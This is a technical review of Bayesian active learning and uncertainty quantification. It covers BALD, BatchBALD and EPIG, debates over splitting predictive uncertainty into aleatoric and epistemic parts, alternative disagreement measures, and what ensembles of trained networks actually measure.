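The full comparison covered nine methods, counting committees of 2 and of 100 as one. Besides the artificial data, it used eight datasets from the public UCI repository and three tasks of predicting which of two items someone prefers. A preference between two items depends on the difference between their values of f, so the same classifier can be used. BALD was the best method or among the best on every dataset. Houlsby and colleagues also counted how many more labels than BALD each method needed to reach 97.5%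 of the performance achieved with the whole pool labelled. Every other method needed more on average. The closest method needed a median of 1.4 more, but it took much longer to run and required the test inputs in advance.

BALD's advantage was often small. Maximum entropy sampling matched it on many of the real datasets, which Houlsby and colleagues took as a sign that these datasets contained little noise. So the evidence that subtracting the aleatoric term helps came mainly from datasets designed to make methods that don't subtract it do poorly. BALD also sometimes did poorly on the first few labels, perhaps because the Gaussian process's settings were fixed in advance. Houlsby and colleagues suggested choosing the first few inputs at random.

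### Deep networks and Galaxy Zoo

Yarin Gal, Riashat Islam and Zoubin Ghahramani extended BALD to deep networks for images in 2017, using Monte Carlo dropout in place of the posterior.

Using deep networks with dropout weakened the original justification for BALD. BALD equals the expected information gain if the learner updates its posterior by Bayes' rule when the label arrives. In practice, the learner retrains the network with the new label and applies dropout again, and the resulting collection of models isn't guaranteed to be the Bayesian update of the old one. The case for using BALD with deep networks therefore depends more on whether it reduces the number of labels needed.

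Walmsley, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Galaxy Zoo*, tested this on a project in which volunteers classify galaxy images. In an earlier round, volunteers had taken 14 months and given about 60 million responses to cover 304,122 galaxies. Each galaxy's label was the number of volunteers who gave a certain answer, out of about 40 for the first question. The network predicted the probability that a typical volunteer would give that answer, and the BALD score measured how much information the whole count would provide about the network.

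They simulated the process with responses that the project had already collected. For the question of whether a galaxy is smooth or has visible features, they first trained the network on 256 random galaxies, then added the 128 with the highest scores at each of 20 steps. At best, the network needed 256 new galaxies to reach an error that took 640 with random selection, a reduction of 60%. For the harder question of whether a galaxy has a central bar, the best reduction was about 35%, with 1,280 new galaxies instead of 2,048. If the initial random galaxies are counted too, the reductions are 43% and 30%.

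BALD beat random selection in every run, but the gap closed at about 3,000 labelled galaxies for the first question and 6,000 for the second. Part of the benefit may have come from a more balanced training set, because smooth galaxies dominate the catalogue and the galaxies BALD scored highly were more often featured or barred. The galaxies chosen for the bar question also tended to be closer and better resolved, and so less ambiguous. BALD should favour such galaxies over blurred images that no volunteer could classify reliably.

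### Choosing many inputs at once

Walmsley and colleagues chose galaxies in groups of 128 or 256 and retrained the network after each group. Filling a group with the highest-scoring images can waste labels. Each of the first two flips of the trick coin scores 0.693 nats, but the two together also score only 0.693, because the first flip determines the second. Similarly, the top 128 images may be near-copies, so that labeling all of them teaches the network little more than labeling one.

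BatchBALD, which Andreas Kirsch, Joost van Amersfoort and Gal proposed in 2019, scores the group jointly by the mutual information between the model and all the labels:

I(y₁,…,y_B;θ|x₁,…,x_B,D).

Scoring a group of inputs together counts the information they share only once. The exact calculation must cover every combination of labels, and ten images with ten classes have ten billion combinations. Kirsch and colleagues therefore built the group one input at a time and sampled combinations instead of listing them all.

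Ober, Diethe and colleagues (2024) showed in *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* that BatchBALD can still choose the same input twice. For example, if two models predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) for an input, one label provides 0.368 nats of information, and a second, independent label for that input adds 0.146. Labelling a different input, for which the same models predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), would add only 0.024, so BatchBALD would choose the first input again.

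Ober and colleagues attribute this to a confusion of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. But when labels are noisy, a second label for the same input can be the best way to find out which model is right, and the joint score correctly measures its value. Repetition is wasteful if the second label would just copy the first, or if coverage matters more than identifying the model.

Their alternative ignores the labels and selects inputs whose predicted probabilities vary a lot across models without varying together. It scores a group by the determinant of the covariance matrix of those probabilities, which is 0 if the group contains the same input twice. They compared the methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using groups of 1, 10 and 50 inputs with five runs of each. Their method was slightly more accurate for single inputs, and more accurate and much faster for larger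 groups. They interpret the single-input result as evidence that BALD itself confuses the two kinds of uncertainty, but a slight gain over five runs on one dataset only weakly supports that claim.

### Information about the wrong thing

In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) trace a more basic problem with BALD to the quantity it maximises, which is the information a label is expected to give about the model's parameters. Most people who train a classifier care about its predictions for certain inputs, not its parameters, and a label can reveal a lot about the parameters without improving those predictions.

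Suppose the forecaster has two separate trick coins and must bet on the first. Looking at either coin removes 0.693 nats of uncertainty about the world, so BALD ranks them equally, although looking at the second doesn't help with the bet.

Bickford Smith and colleagues prove that this mismatch can be arbitrarily large. In their example, a Gaussian process predicts a number at each point on a line, and only its predictions at points between 0 and 1 matter. The learner measures at M points spaced M apart, all far from that interval. Each measurement gives about 0.347 nats of information about the function at its own location, so 100 measurements give almost 35 nats. As M grows, the total information goes to infinity while the information about predictions in the interval goes to zero.

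Giving BALD more inputs to choose from can therefore make it perform worse. In a two-dimensional classification problem, accuracy fell as the pool of candidates grew, because a larger pool contains more extreme points and BALD selected them. With 100,000 candidates, BALD did far worse than random selection. The candidates and the test inputs came from the same distribution, so the failure wasn't caused by a mismatch between them.

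Their replacement is the expected predictive information gain, or EPIG. It draws a target input x* from the inputs the user cares about and measures how much the candidate's label y would reveal about the target's label y*:

EPIG(x) = E I(y;y*|x,x*),

where the expectation runs over targets. For the bet, EPIG is 0.693 for looking at the first coin and 0 for looking at the second. EPIG can never exceed the BALD score, because the candidate's label bears on the target's label only through what it reveals about the model. An input with a BALD score near 0 is therefore not worth labelling by either standard, but one with a high BALD score may or may not be.

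The comparison on handwritten digits used three pools. One had equal numbers of each digit, one had ten times as many examples of each digit from 5 to 9 as of each digit from 0 to 4, and one had all ten digits although the task was only to tell 1s from 7s. EPIG led to higher accuracy than BALD in all three, by the widest margin in the last. It kept its advantage when the targets were drawn from the pool, which requires no knowledge of the test inputs. On three UCI datasets, with a random forest and with a neural network, EPIG beat BALD in some cases and matched it in others. For a classifier, EPIG takes more computation than BALD because the calculation repeats for each sampled target.

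EPIG has the same aim as MacKay's 1992 criterion, which chose data to improve predictions at fixed inputs. McCallum and Nigam preferred typical documents, which was a rougher way to avoid irrelevant ones.

### How the score came to be called epistemic uncertainty

Lindley and MacKay described the quantity as information. Houlsby and colleagues described it in terms of disagreement, and contrasted "model uncertainty" with "observation uncertainty". Gal, Islam and Ghahramani published their work on BALD in the same period as Gal and Kendall's work, which popularized the terms "epistemic" and "aleatoric". In 2018, Lewis Smith and Gal studied the mutual information as a measure of epistemic uncertainty in its own right, for detecting images altered to fool a network.

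By 2022, it was routine to call the two parts of the decomposition aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, as Kirsch and Gal (2022) do in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*. They also point out that not every measure of disagreement captures the epistemic part. For example, if two models both assign equal probability to two classes, labels drawn from them differ half the time even though the models agree completely. The rate at which these labels differ therefore reflects total uncertainty.

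The new name suited the score's behaviour on noisy points, because BALD gives them low scores once the models agree that their labels are random. Bickford Smith and colleagues found in Gaussian process experiments that the score rose with distance from the training data. This wastes labels when the score is used to choose which data to label, but it is useful for flagging unfamiliar inputs.

Flagging unfamiliar inputs requires more of the score than choosing which inputs to label. A learner only has to rank the inputs in a pool, and a bad choice wastes only one label before it retrains. Someone who flags inputs needs a score that is meaningful for a single input, and often never finds out the right label. The derivation also concerns the information in one label, which may be only part of the uncertainty that more data would remove. Kirsch and Gal write that a prediction with low epistemic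 uncertainty can be trusted if the Bayesian model is well specified and well calibrated. MacKay had warned about the first of these assumptions in 1992.

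## Is the epistemic term the uncertainty that more data would remove?

The epistemic term isn't always the uncertainty that more data would remove, even for a learner with the exact posterior. The term is how much the learner expects its uncertainty about a label to fall if it finds out which model is right. More training data has that effect only if the data can reveal the right model, and the actual fall may be larger or smaller than expected. However, Kendall and Gal described epistemic uncertainty as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data", and many researchers have since used "epistemic" and "reducible" as synonyms. Researchers also disagree about whether the term measures ignorance at all.

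### Six properties of a good measure

With two possible labels, the epistemic term depends only on the learner's belief about p, the probability that the label is 1. A posterior over networks provides such a belief, because each network gives a value for p. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer and colleagues list six properties that measures of uncertainty should have. They take complete ignorance to be a uniform belief, under which every p from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

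| Desired property | Does the entropy split have it? |
|---|---|
| No measure is ever negative | Yes |
| The epistemic term is 0 if the learner is certain of p | Yes |
| Total uncertainty and the epistemic term are greatest for a uniform belief | Not for the epistemic term |
| Both rise when the belief spreads out around the same mean | The epistemic term rises, but total uncertainty stays the same |
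| Total uncertainty and the aleatoric term rise when the belief moves towards p = 1/2 without changing shape | Yes for total uncertainty, and for the aleatoric term if the belief is symmetric |
| The epistemic term stays the same when the belief moves without changing shape | No |

The epistemic term rises when the belief spreads out without changing its mean. The entropy of the averaged prediction stays the same, but the average entropy falls because entropy is a concave function of p (its graph curves downward). The epistemic term is the difference between the two, so it grows. Wimmer and colleagues also mistakenly write that the term lacks this property, and *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier, 2026) repeats the claim. The example in the original paper replaces an even split between p = 0.45 and p = 0.95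 with a uniform belief. This doesn't test the property because it changes the mean from 0.70 to 0.50, and the epistemic term rises anyway, from 0.168 to 0.193 nats.

The epistemic term does change under shifts, but only slightly in their example. A uniform belief from 0.3 to 0.7 has an epistemic term of 0.027 nats, which rises to 0.030 when the range moves to 0.45 to 0.85. (The paper gives 0.04 and 0.08 bits, but the second figure should also be about 0.04.) The term rises because mutual information gives a fixed spread more weight near 0 and 1. Alamri and colleagues prove that, among measures of disagreement that come from a scoring rule in the same way, only those based on squared distance are unaffected by shifts. They therefore see this property as a choice of scoring rule, not a requirement for every measure.

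### Is a uniform belief the greatest ignorance?

The serious disagreement is over the uniform belief. A learner who holds it has an epistemic term of 0.193 nats. The forecaster with the trick coin, who is certain that p is either 0 or 1 and considers the two equally likely, has an epistemic term of 0.693 nats, the maximum for two labels.

Wimmer and colleagues think this order is backwards. The second learner has ruled out every value of p except two, while the first hasn't ruled out any. A single label would tell the second learner the value of p, but would only lower the first learner's epistemic term from 0.193 to 0.137. On this view, mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) treats epistemic uncertainty as higher when the posterior is less concentrated, which also suggests that the first learner has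 more.

The argument for the opposite answer is that the prediction concerns the label, not p. Learning p would leave the second learner with no uncertainty about the label, but it would leave the first with an average of 0.5 nats, because most of the possible coins are unpredictable even when p is known. In the one-dollar bet, learning p would raise the expected payout from 50 cents to 75 cents for the first learner and to a dollar for the second.

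Two of the six properties also conflict. One requires a belief's score to rise when the belief is spread out further with the same mean, and the other requires the uniform belief to have the highest score. The uniform belief can be spread out by moving each possible p to 1 with probability p and to 0 otherwise, which gives an even split between 0 and 1 and keeps the mean at 1/2. The first property requires this split to score higher than the uniform belief, and the second forbids it. No measure can satisfy both, so the epistemic term's failure to give the uniform belief the top score is a weaker objection than it first appears.

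It's also doubtful that a uniform belief represents ignorance. Someone who knows that a factory makes coins of every bias in equal numbers has the same uniform belief as someone who knows nothing about the coin. Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge this and point to researchers who represent ignorance with a set of probabilities instead of a distribution over them. Within the Bayesian framework, the simplest resolution is that the epistemic term measures how much a learner would gain from finding out p, which can be little even when the learner knows very little about p.

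Their objection to adding the two terms depends on the same premise, that the uniform belief deserves the maximum score. If total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum before any data arrive, and they share a scale, then they are equal at that point. That leaves nothing for aleatoric uncertainty, even if the label really is a coin flip. Total minus epistemic uncertainty would then be at best a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty. Someone who doesn't accept the premise can keep the sum.

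The aleatoric term rose in the coin example as flips arrived, but it can also fall. Wimmer and colleagues enlarged the training set in four experiments, and in three of them the aleatoric estimate started high and fell. More data therefore removed some of the uncertainty that the split treats as irreducible, although errors in approximating the posterior also affect these results.

### A forecast of how far uncertainty will fall

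The argument from the bet measures uncertainty by its consequences for a decision. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues make this the definition. A learner's uncertainty is the loss it expects if it takes the action that looks best to it:

h[p] = min over a of E[ℓ(a,z)],

where z is the unknown quantity, a is an action, ℓ(a,z) is the resulting loss and the expectation uses the learner's own predictive distribution p.

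The choice of loss determines the measure of uncertainty, h. If the learner must predict a number and the loss is the squared error, the best prediction is the mean, and h is the variance. If it must report a probability for every label and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the label that occurs, it does best to report its actual probabilities, and h is the entropy. If it must pick a single label and the loss is 1 when that label is wrong and 0 otherwise, h is 1 minus the highest probability. People who face different decisions may therefore have good reason to measure uncertainty differently.

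Bickford Smith and colleagues define the reducible part as the expected fall in h as the amount of new data grows without limit. The expectation is over the data that the world will actually produce, so the size of the reducible part depends on the loss, how the learner turns data into predictions, and how it collects the data. The epistemic term uses only the learner's current beliefs. Unlike that term, this definition also applies to methods that have no posterior over parameters.

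If unlimited data would lead the learner to a single model, its current posterior gives the probability that each model is that one. The aleatoric term averages the models' entropies, weighted by these probabilities, so it estimates the entropy that will remain. The epistemic term estimates how far the entropy will fall. Both estimates minimize expected squared error under the posterior, but the posterior may be inaccurate when the learner has seen little data.

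The coin with a uniform prior shows how poorly the epistemic term measures the uncertainty that more data would remove. Suppose the coin is fair, but the learner doesn't know this. With unlimited flips, the entropy of the learner's forecast will settle at 0.693 nats.

| Flips seen | Epistemic term | Actual long-run fall in entropy | Actual average information from the next flip |
|---|---|---|---|
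| none | 0.193 | 0 | 0.193 |
| 1 head | 0.137 | −0.057 | 0.085 |
| 4 heads, 4 tails | 0.048 | 0 | 0.048 |

Before the first flip, the epistemic term is 0.193 nats. This is the expected fall in the forecast's entropy with unlimited data, but the coin is fair, so the entropy will eventually return to its starting value. After one head, the forecast is 2/3 heads and its entropy is 0.637, so more data will eventually raise the entropy. The epistemic term can't represent this rise because it is never negative. If the coin had two heads, the initial term would be too small, since the entropy would eventually fall by 0.693. The term is correct on average over all the coins that the prior allows, but it can be wrong for the particular coin being flipped.

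The last column of the table is the expected fall in the entropy of the learner's belief about p when the next flip comes from the real coin. The epistemic term is much closer to this quantity, and the two are equal before the first flip, whatever the coin's bias, because heads and tails are then equally informative. Bickford Smith and colleagues found the same pattern with a fair coin and with measurements from a normal distribution whose mean and variance the learner didn't know. They measured the epistemic term's error as an estimate of the information from the next observation, and its error as an estimate of the long-run fall in predictive entropy, after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 observations, averaged over 50 repetitions. Both errors disappeared as data accumulated, but the first was smaller.

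Bickford Smith and colleagues use this result to explain why BALD is a good way to choose which inputs to label. In their active-learning experiments, total uncertainty estimated the long-run fall in uncertainty better than the BALD score did. If BALD worked because it estimated that fall, choosing inputs by total uncertainty should have worked better, but BALD led to more accurate models. Active learning adds only one or a few labels before the model is retrained, so the short-run gain is the one that matters. They don't claim that this holds in every setting, and their results fit the explanation but don't test it directly.

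### Parameters that data never identify

The forecast interpretation assumes that the data eventually lead to one model. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) shows that this is never literally true for neural networks. For example, suppose a model predicts w₁w₂x and the true slope is 6. Unlimited data would establish that w₁w₂ = 6, but not whether the parameters are 2 and 3 or 1 and 6.

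Larger networks have the same ambiguity in two forms. Swapping two hidden units, together with their connections, changes the parameters but not the function the network computes. If the network has more units than it needs, several units can also split one unit's contribution in any proportion, which gives a continuous range of parameter settings with identical predictions. The posterior over the parameters therefore stays spread out no matter how much data is collected, and Rügamer proposes measuring the remaining uncertainty by the variance of the parameters.

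None of this affects the epistemic term, which is 0 once every plausible parameter setting gives the same prediction. The forecast interpretation also still holds, because it only requires the predictions to settle. But the example is a reason not to define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about parameters, which can persist however much data is collected, even when more data would not reduce the uncertainty of any prediction.

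### Young's two-region construction

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs the opposite case, in which the prediction itself stays uncertain. The example combines the fair coin and the trick coin in one learning problem. The input x is 0 or 1. At x = 0, every label is a flip of the fair coin. At x = 1, the label equals a hidden bit J, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and never changes. All the training data come from x = 0, and the learner has to predict the label at x = 1.

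The training labels are fair coin flips whatever J is, so a dataset of any size has the same probability under J = 0 as under J = 1. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of each value of J stays at one half. The forecast at x = 1 is therefore always 50%, and total uncertainty is always log 2, or 0.693 nats. J determines the label at x = 1, so the aleatoric term is 0 and the epistemic term is the full 0.693. The epistemic term stays the same however many training examples there are, but one label from x = 1 would reveal J and reduce it to 0.

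Noise doesn't change the conclusion. Suppose the label at x = 1 matches J only 90% of the time. The epistemic term is then 0.368 nats, and training data from x = 0 still leave it unchanged. One label from x = 1 is no longer enough to remove it, but the term shrinks quickly as more are added. Young proves that its expected value after k such labels is at most 0.6^k, which is 0.006 for ten labels.

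In practice, training data may include a few inputs from the neglected region. Young shows that the epistemic term then shrinks to 0, but slowly if such inputs are rare. With the same 10% noise, and one training input in 10,000 coming from x = 1, the expected term is still at least 0.092 nats after 7,800 examples. So with a limited number of examples, the term can stay high in a region that training rarely reaches, much as it does in one that training never reaches. A diagnostic program trained on scans of adults may have this problem when it receives a child's scan. If children differ from adults in ways that adult scans don't reveal, more adult scans won't reduce the term for the child's scan.

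Young derives an inconsistency theorem from the construction. No classification of predictive uncertainty can satisfy both of these statements:

- Epistemic uncertainty equals the mutual information.
- Epistemic uncertainty is the part that vanishes with more training data.

The proof applies both statements to the noiseless case. Under the first, all of the uncertainty is epistemic. Under the second, none of it is epistemic because it never vanishes, so all of it is aleatoric.

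Young proposes dividing predictive uncertainty into three parts. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even if the learner knew J. Sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty would disappear with unlimited data from the current source. Mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty would disappear only with data from another source. For the noisy version at x = 1, the aleatoric part is 0.325 nats, the sample-reducible part is 0 and the mechanism-reducible part is 0.368. A single epistemic score adds the last two together, so it doesn't indicate whether to collect more data from the current source or from a different one.

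### Data that raise the epistemic term

More data can also increase the epistemic term. Suppose a label y and a hidden bit J are two separate flips of a fair coin. Knowing J doesn't help predict y, so the epistemic term is 0 and the aleatoric term is 0.693. A sensor then reports whether the two flips match. Given that report, J determines y, so the epistemic term rises to 0.693 and the aleatoric term falls to 0.

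Young gives a general formula for the expected fall in the epistemic term after an observation z:

I(J;z|D) − I(J;z|y,D).

The fall in the epistemic term is the information that z provides about J, minus the information z would provide to someone who already knew the label y. For the sensor, the first part is 0 and the second is 0.693, so the epistemic term rises by 0.693. If data from the training region can never provide any information about J on their own, the first part is always 0, and such data can only raise the epistemic term or leave it unchanged.

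Young also measured an increase of this kind, using two Gaussian processes that were identical from −3 to 3, where the training inputs lay, but had different amplitudes outside that range. At the point 4, the average epistemic term rose from 0.0115 nats after 2 observations to 0.0145 after 32. Under exact Bayesian updating, new data never raise total uncertainty on average. When the epistemic term rises, the aleatoric term must therefore fall on average by at least as much, as it does with the sensor. Young's description of such observations as harmful for the prediction is too strong, because they change how much of its uncertainty depends on J without making the prediction worse.

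### Reducible by which data?

Young expects most practitioners to reply to the inconsistency theorem that "reducible" means reducible by some data, not by more of the same data. A label from x = 1 would then count, and the contradiction would disappear. Young answers that this makes reducibility depend on which data one can collect, as in the three-part division. If one can collect any data, the definition of epistemic uncertainty only restates the measure.

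Young also argues that researchers still commonly assume in practice that "more data" means more of the same data, whatever definition they state. They often validate an estimator by showing that its epistemic score falls as the training set grows, and the formula of at least one widely used estimator has this decline built in. An estimator that correctly kept reporting 0.693 at x = 1 as the training set grew would fail this test.

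The criticism is weaker for active learning, which Young also includes, because BALD selects the high-scoring input itself for labeling. If the candidate pool contains x = 1, BALD selects it immediately, and one label removes the uncertainty. BALD fails here only if the pool has the same gap as the training data.

Alamri and colleagues argue that the useful question is which resource would reduce the uncertainty, and they include computing power and a larger family of models as well as data. In one experiment, the true boundary between two classes was curved, but the classifier could draw only a straight line. Even the best straight-line classifier was more uncertain on average than the true label frequencies warranted, and no amount of data could change that. Under the usual reading, this excess uncertainty would count as noise in the labels. Neural networks with one or two hidden units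 per layer also had excess uncertainty after training on 20,000 examples, and making the networks wider removed it.

The aleatoric term can therefore include uncertainty that a better model would remove. More data also may not remove all of the uncertainty in the epistemic term. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) uses a separate term, ontological uncertainty, for doubt about whether the variables, categories and family of models are adequate. The entropy split has no term for this doubt because every entropy in it comes from models inside the family.

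According to Alamri and colleagues, Yusuf Sale and colleagues defended the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in 2026 by arguing that it is always relative to a stated setup. What counts as reducible depends on whether the setup allows more data, extra measurements or a richer family of models. This is close to the rule that Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen gave engineers. The argument preserves the distinction, but the epistemic term alone still can't show what is reducible, because its calculation doesn't specify what may change.

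A trend over several training sets is more informative than a single score. Young turns the result about rising terms into a statistical test. If data from the training source can't reveal J, the epistemic term can't fall on average, so a significant fall shows that they can. In simulations, the test detected a fall in all ten runs with informative data and in none of the ten with uninformative data. But a flat trend is only weak evidence that the data are uninformative, since the term may be falling slowly. The test also needs the exact epistemic term, which is available when the researcher has specified all the possible models, but not for an ordinary network.

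### Rival measures

Several researchers have proposed replacements for the mutual information. Most still average a divergence between predictions, but change which predictions are compared. The mutual information compares each plausible model's prediction with the averaged prediction, which may be one that no plausible model makes, as with the trick coin.

Expected pairwise divergence compares the models with one another instead:

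E KL(p_θ‖p_θ′),

where θ and θ′ are two independent draws from the posterior. Andrey Malinin proposed it in 2019, and Kajetan Schweighofer and colleagues analysed it in depth in 2023. It equals the expected extra loss, under the logarithmic rule, from predicting with one randomly chosen model when another is right. The mutual information is the corresponding loss from predicting with the average, so which of them is relevant depends partly on what one deploys. The pairwise measure also has no ceiling. If two models give 99% to opposite labels, it is 2.25 nats, and if they give 99.9%, it is 3.45. The mutual information barely changes, from 0.637 to 0.685, because it can't exceed log 2.

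Reverse mutual information, which Malinin and Mark Gales proposed in 2021, keeps the averaged prediction but swaps the order of the comparison:

E KL(p̄‖p_θ),

where p̄ is the averaged prediction. It becomes large when some plausible model almost rules out a label that the others consider likely. The expected pairwise divergence is exactly the sum of the mutual information and the reverse mutual information.

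Variance is the main alternative from outside this group. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024), in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, apply the variance split to each class separately. The epistemic part for class c is Var(p_c), the variance of the models' probabilities for that class. It doesn't change when the whole belief shifts, and it shows which classes the models disagree about. Grünefeld and colleagues write that it avoids the failures that Wimmer and colleagues found, but this isn't true of the uniform belief:

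| Belief about p | Mutual information | Reverse mutual information | Pairwise divergence | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.193 | 0.307 | 0.500 | 0.083 |
| even split between 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.511 | 0.879 | 0.160 |
| even split between 0 and 1 | 0.693 | infinite | infinite | 0.250 |

The uniform belief scores lowest of the three on all four measures. Each measure rises when a belief spreads out around the same mean, so the belief split between 0 and 1 must score higher than the uniform one.

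The infinite values in the table are a practical drawback of the pairwise and reverse measures. They occur whenever one model gives a label zero probability and another does not, even if the models mostly agree. In an example from Alamri and colleagues, one model predicts (1/2, 1/2, 0) and another predicts (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Both measures are infinite, although the mutual information is only 0.132 nats.

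A more general approach starts from a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters the best expected score when they report their true beliefs. Each rule has its own version of entropy and divergence, and the entropy and variance splits are two cases. Users can therefore choose a measure that fits their decision, as Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend.

In 2025, Nikita Kotelevskii and colleagues used scoring rules to generate a family of measures. They started from the expected loss under the true distribution of labels and replaced that unknown distribution with various Bayesian estimates. The family includes the pairwise and reverse measures, and others that compare models with the geometric mean of their predictions. Alamri and colleagues object that listing every combination doesn't indicate which one to use. They also show that some of these measures include the divergence between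 the ordinary average and the geometric mean, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean the models are further apart.

These alternatives all depend only on the learner's current belief about p, so none of them measures the uncertainty that more training data would remove. In Young's construction, no number of labels from x = 0 changes the belief at x = 1, so none of these scores changes there either.

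## What does disagreement between trained networks measure?

Disagreement between trained networks mostly measures how much their predictions depend on random choices in training, such as the starting parameters. It can be a useful guide to how much the data leave unknown, but it can also greatly understate or overstate it. Practitioners compute the epistemic term from a few models that stand in for the exact posterior, so the result depends on what makes those models differ.

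### What each method varies

| Method | What differs between the models | What the models share |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | which units are off in each run | one set of trained parameters |
| Laplace approximation | parameters drawn from a normal distribution around the trained ones | one solution |
| Variational inference | parameters drawn from a simple distribution that training fits to the posterior | the fitted distribution |
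| Deep ensemble | starting parameters and order of the training data | training data and architecture |
| Bootstrap ensemble | weight of each training example, and usually the starting parameters | architecture |

The Laplace approximation uses the curvature of the training loss to set the width of its normal distribution. The distribution is narrow in directions where a small parameter change makes the fit much worse, and wide in directions where it barely affects the fit. Variational inference searches a family of easily sampled distributions for the one closest to the posterior. Dropout and the Laplace approximation stay near a single solution, while the members of a deep ensemble can reach quite different ones.

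Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, summarises the case for treating ensemble members as approximate samples from the posterior. Random starting points lead to different solutions, training on random batches adds noise, and weight decay, which keeps the parameters small, acts like a prior. But nothing in ordinary training makes the frequency of a solution match its posterior probability.

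Only experiments can show whether an ensemble's networks disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, as *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out for networks that stand in for engineering simulations.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much disagreement models lose by sharing part of their training. They trained small networks to predict text one character at a time. Some networks trained separately from the start, while others branched off from a common run and saw the remaining data in different orders. Their measure, the spread, is the average divergence from the pooled prediction to each member's prediction. It nearly equals the epistemic term when the members differ only a little. The share of the spread that branching removed was roughly

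0.857 (b/T)^0.445,

where b/T is the fraction of training that the models had in common. By this formula, models that share the first tenth of their training lose 31% of the spread of independent models, and models that share half lose 63%. Among independent models, most of the spread came from the starting parameters, since changing the data order as well added only about 4%.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tested low-rank adaptation, which saves compute by freezing a trained model and training only small matrices added to its parameters. The spread was two to four times smaller than when they continued training all the parameters from the same point. They infer that methods that sample only around the end of one training run also miss much of the variation, but they didn't test those methods directly.

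### Variation from the data and variation from training

A statistician who avoids priors can still ask how much a prediction would change if the training data had been a different sample from the same source. The bootstrap simulates such samples. Jain and Bates use a version of the bootstrap in which they give each training example a random weight, train a network on the reweighted data, and repeat with new weights. They compute the epistemic term from the resulting networks. They prove that the ratio of this estimate to the Bayesian mutual information approaches 1 as the dataset grows. The proof assumes that the model family contains the true model, that the data identify a single best parameter setting, and that training finds it.

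Training a real network is random too, so the bootstrap estimate is the sum of two parts:

- The data part is the disagreement between reweighted datasets, after averaging the predictions of many training runs on each.
- The training part is the average disagreement between runs on the same reweighted dataset.

A deep ensemble has only one dataset, so its epistemic term can contain only a training part.

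Jain and Bates measured both parts on four tasks. For CIFAR-10, they trained 25 networks on each of 25 reweighted datasets and another 25 on the original data, 650 in all. The ImageNet task used about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. For the skin task, they trained small networks to classify lesions as benign or malignant, using a larger network's features from 900 images. For the news task, they fine-tuned a small language model to sort articles into four topics.

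| Measure | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | News topics | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data part ÷ training part | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| Deep ensemble's term ÷ training part | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Rank correlation of the ensemble's term with the training part | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The ratios, which are slopes of lines fitted across the test inputs, imply that a deep ensemble captures about 88% of the bootstrap estimate on CIFAR-10 but only about half on the skin task, where data are scarce. The size of the data part also depends on the type of bootstrap. With the more common version, which leaves some examples out entirely, the ratio for CIFAR-10 rises from 0.11 to 0.24. With 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images and the original weights, the ratio is 0.21 and the rank correlation falls to 0.79.

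Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, found a similar pattern when networks predicted a number from taxi data. The variance between ensemble members matched the variance from training alone and was systematically lower than the combined variance from data and training. They present this as a failure of ensembles, while Jain and Bates present their own result as an explanation of why ensembles work. Both papers agree on what ensembles measure, and their difference in emphasis depends largely on how much variance ensembles miss.

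The proof gives ensembles less support than Jain and Bates suggest. If the data determine a single best parameter setting and training always finds it, every run on the same dataset produces the same predictions, so the training part is 0. The theorem therefore shows only that the data part is correct, but the training part was the larger one in all four experiments. Jain and Bates acknowledge that the assumptions of a correct model and a single best setting are doubtful for deep networks. Their experiments are good evidence that ensembles measure training randomness, but not that this randomness equals the Bayesian quantity.

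The distinction also matters for anyone trying to reduce the uncertainty. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) shows that averaging m independent runs divides the variance from training by m, so Jain and Bates suggest that enlarging the ensemble may help more than collecting more data. But the ensemble's epistemic term won't reflect the improvement, because it measures how much the members differ, not how much their average would vary across retrainings of the whole ensemble.

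### When training settles on one answer

Young proves that disagreement can vanish while the true epistemic term stays large. The theorem assumes that exactly one prediction minimises the expected loss, that the networks can represent it, and that longer training brings each of them arbitrarily close to it. The networks therefore converge to the same prediction, and their disagreement falls to 0. The true epistemic term depends only on the problem, so longer training doesn't change it.

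Young tested this on the two-region problem, in which labels from one region reveal nothing about the hidden bit that governs labels in the other. Each training example was a copy of the problem with a new hidden bit. The network received 12 coin flips from the uninformative region and had to predict a label from the other one. That label matches the hidden bit 90% of the time, so the true epistemic term is 0.368 nats.

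The coin flips don't help with the prediction, and each value of the bit occurs in half of the copies, so the best prediction is always 50%. Its average loss is 0.693 nats, compared with 1.204 for a network that always gives one label 90%. Training therefore pushes every network towards 50%. In a faithful sample from the posterior, half of the members would instead predict 90% and half 10%, and their disagreement would be 0.368 nats.

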